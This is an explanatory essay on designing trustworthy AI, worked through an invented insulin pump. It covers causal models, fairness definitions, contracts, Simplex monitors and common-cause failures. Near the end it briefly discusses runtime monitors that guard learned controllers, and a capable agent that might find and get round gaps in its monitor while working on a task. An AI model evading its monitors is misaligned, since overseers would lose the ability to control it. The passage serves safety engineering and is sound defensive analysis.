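The content of the explanation probably matters. A study of 28 clinicians found that more elaborate explanations were harder to understand and made diagnoses worse. But *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching to the AI's answer by 12 per cent among people experienced in answering quiz-style questions. People can check such evidence for themselves. For the pump, "2.0 units, assuming 0.6 still active and no exercise today" would be more useful than a bar chart, because the user knows whether she has been cycling.

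To evaluate that message, a manufacturer could show users new situations and ask them what the controller will do, or which doses they should refuse. Asking users whether they understood the message would be a poor test. *Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026) describes the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to think they understand a system until someone asks them to explain it step by step.

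It would also have to report the results for suitable and unsuitable doses separately. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that users without explanations refuse 8 of the 10 unsuitable doses in every 1,000, as before, and accept 891 of the 990 suitable ones, for a total of 899 correct decisions. With explanations, they refuse 6 unsuitable doses and accept 941 suitable ones, for a total of 947. The share of correct decisions rises by nearly five percentage points, but the pump delivers four unsuitable doses instead of two.

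## Drawing and testing a causal model

Meyer-Vitali's second principle is to use a causal model, whose variables correspond to real things, for questions such as what a dose of 2.0 units would do to the user. An explanation of why the controller proposed that dose does not predict its effect.

### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

A structural causal model is a graph of causes and effects, with equations that determine each variable's value from its causes. In Meyer-Vitali's example, arrows run from X and Y to Z, and the equation is Z = 2X + 3Y. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues, 2023) defines such a model by its background variables (whose values come from outside the model), the variables it explains, its equations, and the probabilities for the background variables. Meyer-Vitali's example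 omits the probabilities, which limits the questions it can be used to answer.

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who pioneered these models, sorts causal questions into seeing, doing and imagining.

- Seeing: if X is 1 higher in one record than in another, how much higher should we expect Z to be? If X and Y are unrelated, the answer is 2. If something outside the graph makes Y always equal to X, the answer is 5, because Y is also 1 higher.
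- Doing: if someone forces X up by 1, how much does Z rise? The answer is 2 in both cases, because forcing X does nothing to Y. Pearl writes do(X = x) for such an intervention.
- Imagining: in one case X was 3 and Z was 12. What would Z have been if X had been 1? The equation gives Y = 2 for that case, so Z would have been 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 8.

The last answer is a counterfactual. It uses what actually happened to work out Y, which someone predicting a new case would not know.

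The equation also describes cause and effect in only one direction, from X and Y to Z. We can rewrite it as X = (Z − 3Y) / 2, but forcing Z to 20 would not change X, just as warming a thermometer in your hand does not heat the room.

Ganguly and colleagues assume that background variables are independent. If X and Y move together, Meyer-Vitali's graph is therefore missing a confounder, which is a common cause of two variables.

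### An adjustment, step by step

Suppose the pump's manufacturer wants to know whether a dose prevents high glucose over the next few hours. An engineer could proceed as follows:

1. List the variables that might matter, including any that nobody recorded.
2. Draw an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another.
3. Mark the confounders of the dose and the later glucose.
4. Choose which variables to adjust for.
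5. Estimate the effect.
6. Try to refute the estimate.

The graph can't contain loops. Glucose and the dose affect each other, so glucose at noon and glucose at three o'clock have to be separate variables.

She keeps the arithmetic short by limiting her first graph to three variables: meal, dose and high glucose afterwards. The meal is a confounder because it makes a dose more likely and also raises glucose. She has 1,000 invented records.

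| | Dosed | High afterwards | Not dosed | High afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meal | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| No meal | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All records | 500 | 165 (33%) | 500 | 120 (24%) |

In each of the upper rows, glucose was high less often after a dose of insulin than without one. The bottom row makes insulin look harmful, since glucose was high after 33 per cent of doses and on 24 per cent of the occasions without one. This happens because 80 per cent of the doses accompanied a meal, compared with 20 per cent of the occasions without a dose.

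Adjustment asks what would happen if everyone received a dose, with meals as common as they are now. Half the records include a meal, so each row gets a weight of one half:

- everyone dosed: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%
- nobody dosed: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%

If the graph is right, insulin halves the risk of high glucose. The size of the benefit depends on the weights. In a population where only 30 per cent of the records include a meal, the same calculation gives a risk of 15.5 per cent with insulin and 31 per cent without it.

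Dividing the records into groups stops working when there are many confounders. Twelve yes-or-no confounders make 4,096 groups, more than she has records. A common remedy, propensity score matching, estimates each record's probability of a dose and compares dosed and undosed records with similar probabilities. In her data, this probability would be 0.8 with a meal and 0.2 without.

Matching still needs pairs of records, one of each kind, from similar situations. If the learned controller always does the same thing in the same situation, its own records contain no such pairs, and collecting more records from it will not help.

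### Variables to leave alone

Adjusting for every variable on record can create errors. For example, insulin affects glucose three hours after the dose partly by changing glucose at one hour. If she compares only records with the same one-hour reading, she removes much of the effect she is trying to measure.

Controlling for a variable that both the dose and the outcome influence is worse. Suppose support staff review every record with either a dose or high glucose, and the engineer studies only the reviewed records. These include all 500 dosed records, of which 33 per cent show high glucose. They include only the 120 undosed records with high glucose, so 100 per cent of the undosed records in the study are high. Insulin would appear to reduce high glucose even if it did nothing.

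She cannot tell from the table which kind of variable she has. Suppose the same numbers came from a trial of a drug that makes people hungry, with the dose assigned at random. The meal would then be an effect of the drug, and the raw comparison of 33 against 24 per cent would correctly measure the drug's total effect. The correct conclusion would be the opposite because the arrow between the drug and the meal would be reversed.

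### Trying to refute the estimate

An easy test is to replace the real doses with random labels and repeat the calculation. The estimated effect should fall to about zero. If it doesn't, the software probably has a mistake. The test can't detect missing confounders.

A more revealing test uses an outcome that the dose cannot have affected, such as glucose an hour before it. If users in the same meal group who received a dose already had higher glucose than those who didn't, the dose did not cause that difference. This estimate would probably fail the test, because the pump's controller uses current glucose to choose the dose. The engineer would then have to add starting glucose to the graph and adjust for it too.

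She can also work out how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain the difference between dosed users and the others, which is 40 percentage points among the records with a meal. Perhaps people who dose after a meal also tend to go for a walk. If a walk lowers the chance of high glucose by 50 points, the share of users who walk would have to be 80 points higher among dosed users than among the others to explain all of it. That seems unlikely, so walking alone probably doesn't explain the result, though several hidden differences together might.

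The best test is an experiment. The manufacturer could randomly assign users to one of two dosing settings that doctors consider safe. A random choice has no common cause with later glucose, so random assignment removes the arrows into the dose, including those from variables that nobody thought of.

### Whether the variable measures the thing meant

In the calculation above, "meal" means that somebody ate, but the records contain only what users entered. Suppose users forget to log half their meals, whether or not they take a dose. Half of each number in the table's top row then moves into the row below, and the adjusted comparison becomes 31 against 33 per cent. Most of insulin's estimated benefit disappears, although the graph and the arithmetic are correct.

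Meyer-Vitali discusses grounding mainly as a philosophical question, including whether an agent needs physical contact with the world. The pump has this contact through a sensor under the user's skin, but its meal variable may still be nearly useless. For an engineer, the practical question is whether each recorded variable measures what she intends it to measure.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied the best-known failure of this kind in 2019. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future health costs, and its users treated the prediction as a measure of medical need. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm ranked the Black patients lower. Because it predicted costs well for both groups, testing its accuracy on new cost records would not have revealed the problem.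 To find it, the researchers had to compare the scores with other evidence of how ill the patients were.

The pump's manufacturer could do something similar by asking a sample of users to photograph everything they eat for a week. It should then compare the photographs with the log for different groups of users separately, since some groups may log far fewer of their meals.

Sometimes the variable is sound, but engineers ask what it predicts when they need to know what would happen if they acted on the prediction. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described models that had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively, often in intensive care. The prediction was accurate under existing care, but using it to send people with asthma home could have killed them by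 removing the treatment that kept their risk low. The researchers could find and correct the rule because their model was readable.

*Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026), a study of hospital data, reports that a model of injury risk appeared to work because different measurements were missing for injured and uninjured patients. Its predictions reflected how staff measured the patients rather than the patients' risk of injury.

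### Does causal knowledge make predictions robust?

Meyer-Vitali claims that causal models avoid the brittleness of machine learning because they can separate relevant variables from irrelevant ones. The theory is that a causal mechanism stays the same when its surroundings change, so a model that predicts an outcome only from its causes should keep working in a new hospital or country.

Causal modelling works when researchers build the data to fit the theory. In a demonstration from *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shape determines each object's label, while colour matches the label in most training cases and mismatches it in most test cases. When colour matched the label in 98 per cent of training cases, a model trained in the ordinary way was only 14 per cent accurate on the test. A predictor limited to shape stayed near 85 per cent, but someone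 had to specify that shape was the cause.

Methods that must discover the causal structure from data do much less well. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) describes a similar test with coloured digits, in which guessing would score about 50 per cent. Ordinary training scored 27.2 per cent, and a new method that selects a causal structure from the data scored 45.2 per cent. An older method that enforced the wrong causal structure did worse than ordinary training, so using a wrong causal graph can be worse than using none.

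#### A theorem about robust agents

The strongest theoretical support comes from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which proves that any agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. An agent adapts, in this sense, if its regret, the shortfall from the best possible choice, stays below a limit after every change. As the regret falls to zero, the approximation becomes exact.

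The proof shows how to recover the causal model from the agent's choices. In a simplified version, an agent bets on whether a user's glucose will be high, knowing that researchers will force it high with probability *q* and otherwise leave it alone. If the natural chance of high glucose is 20 per cent, the best bet switches from "not high" to "high" at *q* = 0.375, where the total chance of high glucose is 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. Researchers who observe the switching point can therefore calculate the natural chance. If they impose a meal and the switching point moves, they can also infer that meals affect glucose.

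The theorem doesn't cover the pump's controller, because Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables used to judge it. That holds for a bet on the glucose level but not for a dose, which changes the level. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites later work that extends the result to decisions like the dose. A manufacturer also couldn't test a pump on the full set of changes, since it includes every mixture of interventions that alter a variable without reference to the others.

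More importantly for trust by design, the theorem does not imply that people have to write the causal model, or that they could read one that a network had learned. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after such changes, but they assume that the model includes all the common causes, which is the difficult part of modelling the pump.

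#### Sixteen real prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), tested the claim on real data. They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains, such as different groups of people. For each task, they used published research to sort the available features into causes, possible causes and the rest. They trained models on each set and tested them on a domain left out of the training data.

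One task was to predict whether a person had diabetes, with race defining the domains. The causes included education, sex and past smoking. Obesity and diet counted only as possible causes, because a diagnosis can also change how people eat. High blood pressure counted as an effect of diabetes.

Models that used all the features had the best accuracy in the new domain in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. Their accuracy also usually fell less than that of models limited to causes. In seven tasks, the models limited to causes did little more than predict the more common answer every time. Adding effects of the outcome, such as high blood pressure, improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had them. Special causal training methods did no better than ordinary training on the possible causes. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had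 already found that, on images, careful ordinary training matched methods designed for new domains.

This is strong evidence against selecting only known causes, but weaker evidence against causal theory. The strict sets of causes were often tiny. In the task of predicting deaths in hospital, Nastl and Hardt counted 5 of 7,491 features as causes and 1,445 as possible causes. They say that their results do not contradict the theory and that its assumptions probably fail in data of this kind.

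In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied that the features labelled as causes were often the unstable ones. In an income-prediction task, the relations of birthplace and race to income differed greatly between domains, while many non-causal features hardly changed. They inferred that the labels were wrong or that unrecorded confounders affected the relations. In their artificial data, the model limited to causes outperformed the alternative when the non-causal relations reversed, but did worse when they stayed the same.

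In *When Shifts Happen*, a 2026 conference presentation, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues blame hidden confounders that become more or less common from one domain to the next. According to the underlying paper, *When Shift Happens* (2025), one such change can alter the inputs, the outcomes and the relation between them at once. Extra features then help because they carry information about the hidden variable. For example, the user's pulse may indicate that she has been cycling, even though her pulse does not itself lower her glucose.

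Their results also suggest that most of the benefit comes from using a broader list of causes. Boosted decision trees, a standard method for tables of data, reached 69.9 per cent accuracy in new domains with only the strict causes, 76.7 with the possible causes added, and 77.0 with all the variables. Three of the other four methods did slightly better with the possible causes added than with all the variables.

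These replies explain Nastl and Hardt's results but don't give engineers a reliable way to improve on them, because engineers usually can't tell which relations will hold in a new domain before they see it.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) examines the case where engineers have a few labelled examples from the new setting. Causal knowledge supplies several candidate predictors, and the examples help to choose between them. For linear models, the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap in squared error between the best candidate and the others. Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.01 requires about 100 examples and a gap of 0.001 about 1,000. With fewer, no algorithm can reliably benefit from the causal knowledge, even with unlimited data from the old setting. Large shifts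 tend to produce large gaps, so causal knowledge helps most when the new setting is very different from the old one.

All these studies measure prediction. A program that only forecasts tomorrow's glucose should probably use every feature that improves the forecast. A pump that chooses a dose needs an estimate of that dose's effect, which even a good forecast may not provide. Without the meal variable, a model could forecast from the 1,000 records that dosed users are more likely to have high glucose, and the forecast would remain accurate as long as people kept dosing the same way. Nastl and Hardt mention predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, the setting of the asthma problem, as a task where causal methods may help.

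### Fairness, and a definition that needs correcting

Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) that a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different group, taking into account everything else about her that would then have been different. According to Meyer-Vitali, counterfactual fairness holds "when the output is identical for each sensitive input variable". The natural reading of this is a less demanding test, in which engineers change someone's recorded race or sex and check that the output stays the same.

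Suppose an insurer approves a pump for anyone with at least five specialist visits a year, and people in one ethnic group live further from clinics. The invented equation is:

visits = 6 − 2 × (1 for members of the group, 0 for others) + personal tendency

An applicant from the group made four visits, so her personal tendency is 0. The insurer's rule doesn't use ethnicity, so changing her recorded group would not change the refusal, and the rule passes the loose test. But if she had not belonged to the group, she would have made six visits and received the pump, so the refusal is unfair under Kusner and colleagues' definition.

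*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, states the condition formally:

p(ŷ_a(u) | x, a) = p(ŷ_a′(u) | x, a)

Here *x* and *a* are the person's actual features and group, *a′* is another group, *u* stands for background variables that group membership does not affect, and ŷ is the decision. The calculation keeps *u* fixed (her tendency of 0) and lets the number of visits change. The survey's verbal summary uses the phrase "everything else remaining equal", which could lead readers to the same mistake as Meyer-Vitali's sentence. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) makes the distinction clear with the example of a loan applicant, where changing only the recorded gender ignores the other features connected with it.

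To satisfy the definition, the insurer could add two to the visit count for each member of the group. This would require using ethnicity as an input, which the law might forbid, and the correction would be only as accurate as the figure of 2. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that someone must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider. It is not obvious what the same person would be like if she had belonged to another ethnic group all her life.

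*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes some researchers' claim that counterfactual fairness is basically demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates for each group. The two can coincide, because a rule based only on personal tendency will approve equal shares of both groups if tendencies are distributed alike in them. But an insurer could get equal rates by approving the more frequent visitors in one group and the less frequent visitors in the other, and many people would then get a different decision if they changed groups.

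Causal models can make an accusation of unfairness precise, but they do not, in Meyer-Vitali's phrase, "remove bias". People still have to decide which effects of group membership are acceptable.

### One simulation of everything at once

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that fairness, robustness, privacy and explainability conflict because each requires a system's behaviour to stay the same under different changes. For fairness, the change is in a person's group, while for privacy it is the removal of one person's record from the training data. A causal graph shows which routes from input to outcome are relevant to each requirement, so engineers can block some and keep others.

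Binkyte and colleagues illustrate this with 6,000 simulated patients and a model that predicts whether a patient will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. In the graph, age affects laboratory results, insurance type and readmission. The hospital affects readmission through its policies, and also produces a measurement artefact that has no effect on patients. They treat the laboratory results as a legitimate basis for prediction, and insurance as an unfair stand-in for age.

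They compare five methods. The fully causal model, which uses only the laboratory results and the hospital, came first on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. A method with partial causal knowledge, trained on data from additional simulated hospitals, came first on robustness in a hospital left out of the training data.

The design settles much of this in advance, as the paper's section on limitations largely acknowledges:

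- The causal model receives the true graph. In practice, engineers would have to find it.
- The fairness score measures how much predictions change with insurance type, and the causal model never sees insurance type.
- The privacy score measures how well an attacker can infer insurance type, so omitting that variable helps on both scores.
- The explainability score is the share of variation in the predictions that comes from approved features. The causal model has no others and gets full marks automatically.
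- Only the causal model knows directly which hospital a patient attended, which may have helped its accuracy.

The winning model is also not counterfactually fair in Kusner and colleagues' sense. Age affects the laboratory results, so a patient's prediction would have been different if she had been in the other age group. The model is fair only if someone decides that it is acceptable for age to affect predictions through the laboratory results. That may be a sensible medical judgment, but it doesn't come from the graph.

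More varied training beat the full graph only on robustness. The graph shows that hospital policy matters, but not how large its effect is in a hospital absent from the training data.

All the results come from one graph with one set of numbers. Binkyte and colleagues call the simulation a proof of concept and do not claim that the pattern is general, although their conclusion says they "demonstrate" the value of causal models. The simulation shows that a known graph helps engineers see when one change serves two purposes, as removing insurance type does.

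A 2020 paper by Tople and colleagues also supports Meyer-Vitali's claim about privacy. According to Binkyte and colleagues, it found that causal models resist membership inference, an attack that tries to discover whether a particular person's record was in the training data. This is plausible because a model that relies less on accidental patterns is less likely to memorise individuals. But the simulation tests a different attack. Formal methods, which add calibrated noise to give a mathematical privacy guarantee, would typically be expected to do better against membership inference, according to the simulation paper. A manufacturer that needs such a guarantee should use those methods, whether or not it also uses a causal graph.

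### Finding the graph in the data

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer the arrows from data. Many look for patterns of independence. In Meyer-Vitali's model, X and Y may be unrelated overall, but once we know that Z is 12, we can infer from X being 3 that Y is 2. When two unrelated variables become related once we fix a third, this suggests that arrows run from both into the third. Data on only X and Z can't provide this clue. Richens and Everitt point out that, in general, we cannot tell which of two variables is the cause even if we know exactly how they occur together.

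Other algorithms compare data from different environments and look for relations that stay the same. All of them depend on assumptions about hidden variables, noise or the number of records.

The results on real data have been poor. Nastl and Hardt ran three standard algorithms on their prediction tasks to identify the direct causes of the outcome.

| Algorithm | Tasks tried | Tasks in which it found any cause |
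|---|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | 6 | 1 |
| Peter-Clark (PC) | 14 | 4 |
| Fast causal inference (FCI) | 14 | 1 |

When the algorithms did find causes, they found very few, and some were implausible. For example, PC identified the number of weeks someone had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, but Nastl and Hardt reasonably think it is a result of unemployment.

Newer work has had more success with causal discovery but does not reverse the result. In *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, a model that used all the features of one hospital dataset explained 76.1 per cent of the variation in length of stay. The same kind of model explained 74.5 per cent with only the 21 features that FCI selected. The loss is small, and 21 features are easier to inspect. But the three features that causal analysis selected in both of the study's datasets explained only 52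 per cent of the variation in one and 21 per cent in the other.

These scores measure prediction, so they cannot show whether the arrows are right. For the pump, an engineer could use a discovery algorithm to suggest variables she has overlooked and check each arrow against physiology or an experiment.

### Asking a language model

Language models are another source of suggestions. Binkyte and colleagues describe combining them with classical discovery algorithms as promising, and cite work that makes good use of the models' imperfect causal knowledge. The fact that insulin lowers glucose probably appears thousands of times in a model's training data, so the model can draw that arrow without any records. Such recall will be least dependable for the unusual variables that an engineer is most likely to overlook.

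GX-Chen and colleagues tested language models' causal reasoning, rather than their recall, in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025). In a task borrowed from child psychology, the models had to find out which objects switched on a machine. They did well when any one of several objects was enough, but struggled when the machine needed two objects together, even when the evidence was just as good. An engineer who relied on such a model might miss a hazard that arises only when two conditions combine, such as exercise soon after a meal.

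In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), Vashishtha and colleagues used programs and mathematical problems to test how well language models reason about counterfactuals. Leading models were much less accurate when they first had to infer a hidden value, like the Y = 2 above, from what had happened than when they only had to predict the effect of a change.

Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so an engineer who plans to use a current one should test it herself. She could give it the table of 1,000 records, with invented words in place of insulin, meals and glucose, and ask for the total effect of the treatment. In one version, she would state that the middle variable influences who gets the treatment, which makes the right answer 22.5 against 45 per cent. In the other, she would state that the treatment is random and influences the middle variable, which makes the right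 answer 33 against 24 per cent. A model that gives the same answer to both versions is not using the direction of the causal arrows.

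## Dividing the system into parts that can be checked

Meyer-Vitali's third principle, modularity and compositionality, is meant to give each part of the system a job that someone can check. A causal graph shows which of the pump's variables affect one another, but it doesn't define these jobs.

### Contracts

A contract states what a component may assume about its inputs and what it then guarantees about its outputs. The contracts below are invented examples for the pump, for a user with no insulin still active from earlier doses.

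| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The user wears it correctly | The reading is within 15 mg/dL of her true glucose |
| Controller | The reading is within 15 of the truth | The dose is zero, or is at most 5 units and keeps reading − 50 × dose at 87.5 or more |
| Pump | The command is between 0 and 5 units | It delivers within 0.05 units of the command |

The engineers also assume that one unit lowers her glucose by at most 50. They can then show that no dose lowers her glucose below 70. Her true glucose may be up to 15 lower than the reading, and an extra 0.05 units may lower it by up to another 2.5, so the worst result is 87.5 − 15 − 2.5 = 70. If the controller's guarantee had used 70 instead of 87.5, every part could have met its contract while her glucose fell to 52.5.

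This method is called assume-guarantee reasoning. If each part keeps its guarantee whenever its assumptions hold, and the other parts or the environment satisfy those assumptions, then the whole system has the property, and engineers don't have to analyse all the parts at once.

The argument can become circular. When insulin from earlier doses is still active, the controller relies on the pump's delivery record, and the pump relies on the controller's commands. Engineers avoid this circularity by working through the doses in order. The record is correct when the user starts the system. If it is correct before a dose, the command for that dose is valid, so the pump delivers and records the dose correctly, and the record is still correct before the next one.

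An unwritten assumption can lead to a very expensive failure. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost less than a minute after launch because it reused software from Ariane 4. The software worked as designed, but the design assumed Ariane 4's flight path. On Ariane 5's path, a number related to horizontal speed became too large for the format in which the code stored it.

*ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, defines a contract as a pair of logical formulas, an assumption A and a guarantee G. A run of the system satisfies the contract if A is false or G is true (A ⇒ G). The probability that the system satisfies the contract is the total probability of the runs that satisfy it.

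Under this definition, a run in which the assumption fails counts as a success. Suppose a controller's assumptions hold on half of all days, and it breaks its guarantee on 2 per cent of those days. It satisfies its contract on 99 per cent of all days. So does a controller whose assumptions always hold and which breaks its guarantee on 1 per cent of days. But the first controller offers no protection on the half of days when its assumptions fail. A manufacturer therefore has to report how often the assumptions hold as well as how often the part satisfies its contract.

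### What a learned component does to a contract

The sensor's maker may be able to guarantee an error of at most 15, but if a trained network estimates glucose from the sensor's raw signal, the network's developers can usually offer only a statistical guarantee. Zheng and colleagues accept this and recommend that contracts for learned components state probabilities or sets of possible values, along with the conditions under which these hold. They add that writing such a contract does not guarantee that the component meets it.

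Conformal prediction is one way to get the numbers. The developers record the network's error on 999 readings. If the 990th smallest error is 15, the error on the next reading has at least a 99 per cent chance of being 15 or less. This holds regardless of how the network works internally, provided the next reading comes from the same conditions as the other 999. With a reading every five minutes, the error would still exceed 15 about three times a day.

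These small probabilities add up. Bosch and colleagues interviewed a consultant whose customer wanted an underwater vehicle that would do its whole job at the press of a button, which meant dividing the project into 250 testable parts. If each part has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking its contract on a mission, the chance that at least one does is 22 per cent if they fail independently, and could be as high as 25 per cent if they don't. To guarantee a total of no more than 1 per cent without assuming independence, each part's chance would have to be at most 1 in 25,000.

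A more awkward problem is that a statistical guarantee depends on everything upstream of the component. In a 2015 paper on the hidden maintenance costs of machine learning, Sculley and colleagues at Google called this the CACE principle, "changing anything changes everything". A learned model mixes its inputs, so if one input changes and the developers retrain the model, the importance of all the others may change. If they don't retrain it, the model treats the new input as if it were the old one.

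Suppose the pump's old sensor always read 15 too low. The controller learned from the records to make up for this, and gives (reading − 95) / 50 units. When the user's glucose is 160, the sensor reads 145, the controller gives 1 unit, and she ends up at her target of 110. The manufacturer then fits a perfect sensor. It reads 160, the controller gives 1.3 units, and she ends up at 95, so the better sensor has made the dosing worse by putting her 15 below her target.

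Both sensors and the controller satisfy the contract in the table. The proof that her glucose stays above 70 still holds with the new sensor because it covers every error up to 15, but the claim that 99 per cent of doses bring her close to 110 is no longer supported, because the manufacturer measured it with the old sensor. Zheng and colleagues suggest that engineers can replace a learned component without verifying the entire system again if the new one satisfies the same contracts. This is true of guarantees that hold for all permitted inputs. For statistical guarantees, the contract would also have to specify how often each kind of input occurs, and few engineers know this for every connection in a system.

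### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that engineers could use new control software without having to trust it. It has three parts:

- an advanced controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify
- a simple controller that engineers have verified
- a runtime monitor with a switching rule, which determines which controller is in charge.

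The simple controller can do less than the advanced one. In a car it might only brake, and in a drone it might only hover. For the pump, it could stop insulin for a while and then return to a small background dose. Shielding blocks individual actions but leaves the learned controller in charge. Zheng and colleagues use a shield to block a single bad action, and switch to the simple controller when the assumptions behind the learned one no longer hold.

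The difficult part is the switching rule, because it has to act while the simple controller can still prevent harm. Imagine a later version of the pump that can deliver up to 0.1 units at every five-minute reading. The user's glucose is 128 and 1.1 units are active. If the simple controller takes over now and stops the insulin, her glucose will fall to 128 − 1.1 × 50 = 73. If the learned controller stays in charge for one more reading and delivers its maximum, her glucose will fall to 68. The monitor therefore has to switch immediately, even though 128 is a normal reading and the learned controller might not have delivered anything. The rule is to switch whenever

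glucose − 50 × (active insulin + 0.1) < 70

The pump also needs a rule for switching back to the learned controller. If it used the same threshold in both directions, it might switch between controllers every five minutes, so the engineers could require the prediction to recover to 80 first.

Zheng and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot check properties that depend on hidden physical states or future events, or that take too long to compute. The monitor here cannot observe how strongly insulin is acting on this user today, so the figure of 50 in the switching rule remains an assumption. Engineers can use tests to choose a more cautious figure, but the tests provide evidence about the tested conditions, not a formal guarantee.

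### When the controller and the monitor fail together

Suppose that 1 in 100 of the controller's unsuitable doses would cause a dangerous low. At ten doses a day, with 1 per cent of them unsuitable, the controller proposes a dangerous dose about once in 1,000 days. Suppose also that the monitor misses 1 dangerous dose in 100. If the two fail independently, the user has a dangerous low with a probability of

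1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000 per day

which exactly meets the manufacturer's target.

Now suppose that a tenth of the dangerous doses result from a faulty reading by a sensor that both components use. Her glucose is 110 but the sensor reads 180. The controller proposes 1.4 units, and the monitor calculates 180 − 70 = 110 and approves. Her glucose falls to 40. The monitor misses every failure of this kind, so the daily probability becomes

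0.1 × 1/1,000 + 0.9 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 0.000109

or about 1.1 in 10,000, eleven times worse than before. This is a common-cause failure, one fault that defeats several safeguards at once. The table shows why a better monitor hardly helps.

| Dangerous doses caused by the shared sensor | Lows per 100,000 days if the monitor misses 1 in 100 of the rest | Lows per 100,000 days if it misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest |
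|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 10.9 | 10.1 |

The manufacturer would do better to give the monitor its own sensor. Even then, two sensors with the same chemistry could both be wrong for the same reason. For example, paracetamol makes some glucose sensors read too high. The controller and monitor could also share a power supply, a software update, or the wrong figure for the effect of insulin.

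Separate development teams do not guarantee independence either. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately and ran each version on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The programmers tended to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

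Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, warn that engineers cannot validate the assumption that failures are independent. Joint failures are so rare in a good system that tests may not produce any, but this doesn't show that their rate is as low as the product of the individual failure rates.

Rushby and the statistician Bev Littlewood found a partial way round this in 2012, for a monitor so simple that it might contain no faults. Whether the monitor is faultless does not vary from dose to dose, so it can't depend on whether the controller fails on a given day. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the monitor has any fault, and the controller fails once in 1,000 days, the probability of a joint failure on a given day is at most 1 in 100,000. This calculation doesn't assume that the two fail independently. But "faultless" here has to mean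 that the monitor stops every dangerous dose, and a monitor that relies on the controller's sensor cannot do that, however well it is programmed.

### Guarding the learned part or assuring it

Bloomfield and Rushby use this kind of reasoning to argue for a "dependability" view of AI. Engineers who rely on a critical component normally need to understand its behavior almost completely, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for learned components. They would therefore trust the learned part as little as possible and surround it with simpler, preferably conventional, systems that guard it. They contrast this with a "trustworthy" view, in which engineers try to assure the learned part itself. Much work on AI alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend) belongs to this second view, as do the aviation guidelines for training and testing learned components.

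The two views are easy to combine in a product with a lot of conventional engineering. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues that how well guarding works depends largely on how much of the system is AI. At one end is a self-driving car that uses AI mainly for perception. Further along are systems built for a single purpose, such as logistics, where engineers can still work out the hazards. At the far end is a general language model with a few instructions and access to tools. Correct output from such a model is hard to specify, and the only available checker may be another AI model.

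The best argument for guarding is that checking is often easier than doing. A short program can check that a delivery timetable never puts one lorry in two places, even if finding a good timetable required a large network. The pump's dose cap is another example. But such a program cannot check an estimate of the carbohydrate in a photographed meal, because it cannot recognise the food. Bloomfield and Rushby would accept an AI-based checker there if it were different from the main system and demonstrably more reliable. If developers had such an estimator, though, they would probably use it as the main one.

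Even when a learned component has a guard, engineers still have to measure how often the component fails, and measure again after each update, because that rate determines how reliable the guard must be. The pump's monitor is allowed to miss 1 dangerous dose in 100 only because the controller proposes one once in 1,000 days. If the controller proposed one every 10 days, the monitor could miss only 1 in 10,000 for the same level of safety.

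The 2024 report says both views are needed, because most guards for physical systems depend on AI to perceive their surroundings. The 2025 paper is less balanced. It calls the alignment of opaque models "intractable" and tells developers to "stop trying to align AI models". Its practical recommendations, such as external monitors, diverse components and fail-safe designs, don't depend on that conclusion, and all of them work better with a less error-prone model.

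The insulin controller cannot search for gaps in its monitor, but a more capable agent that writes and runs programs might find one while working on its task. Developers who rely on guards to contain such an agent have to show either that it can't get round them or that it won't try, and showing that it won't try means establishing something about the learned part itself.

### What a proof about a neural network covers

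Formal verification is the most rigorous way to check a learned part directly. It can prove that a property holds for every input in a stated range, even an infinite one, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried.

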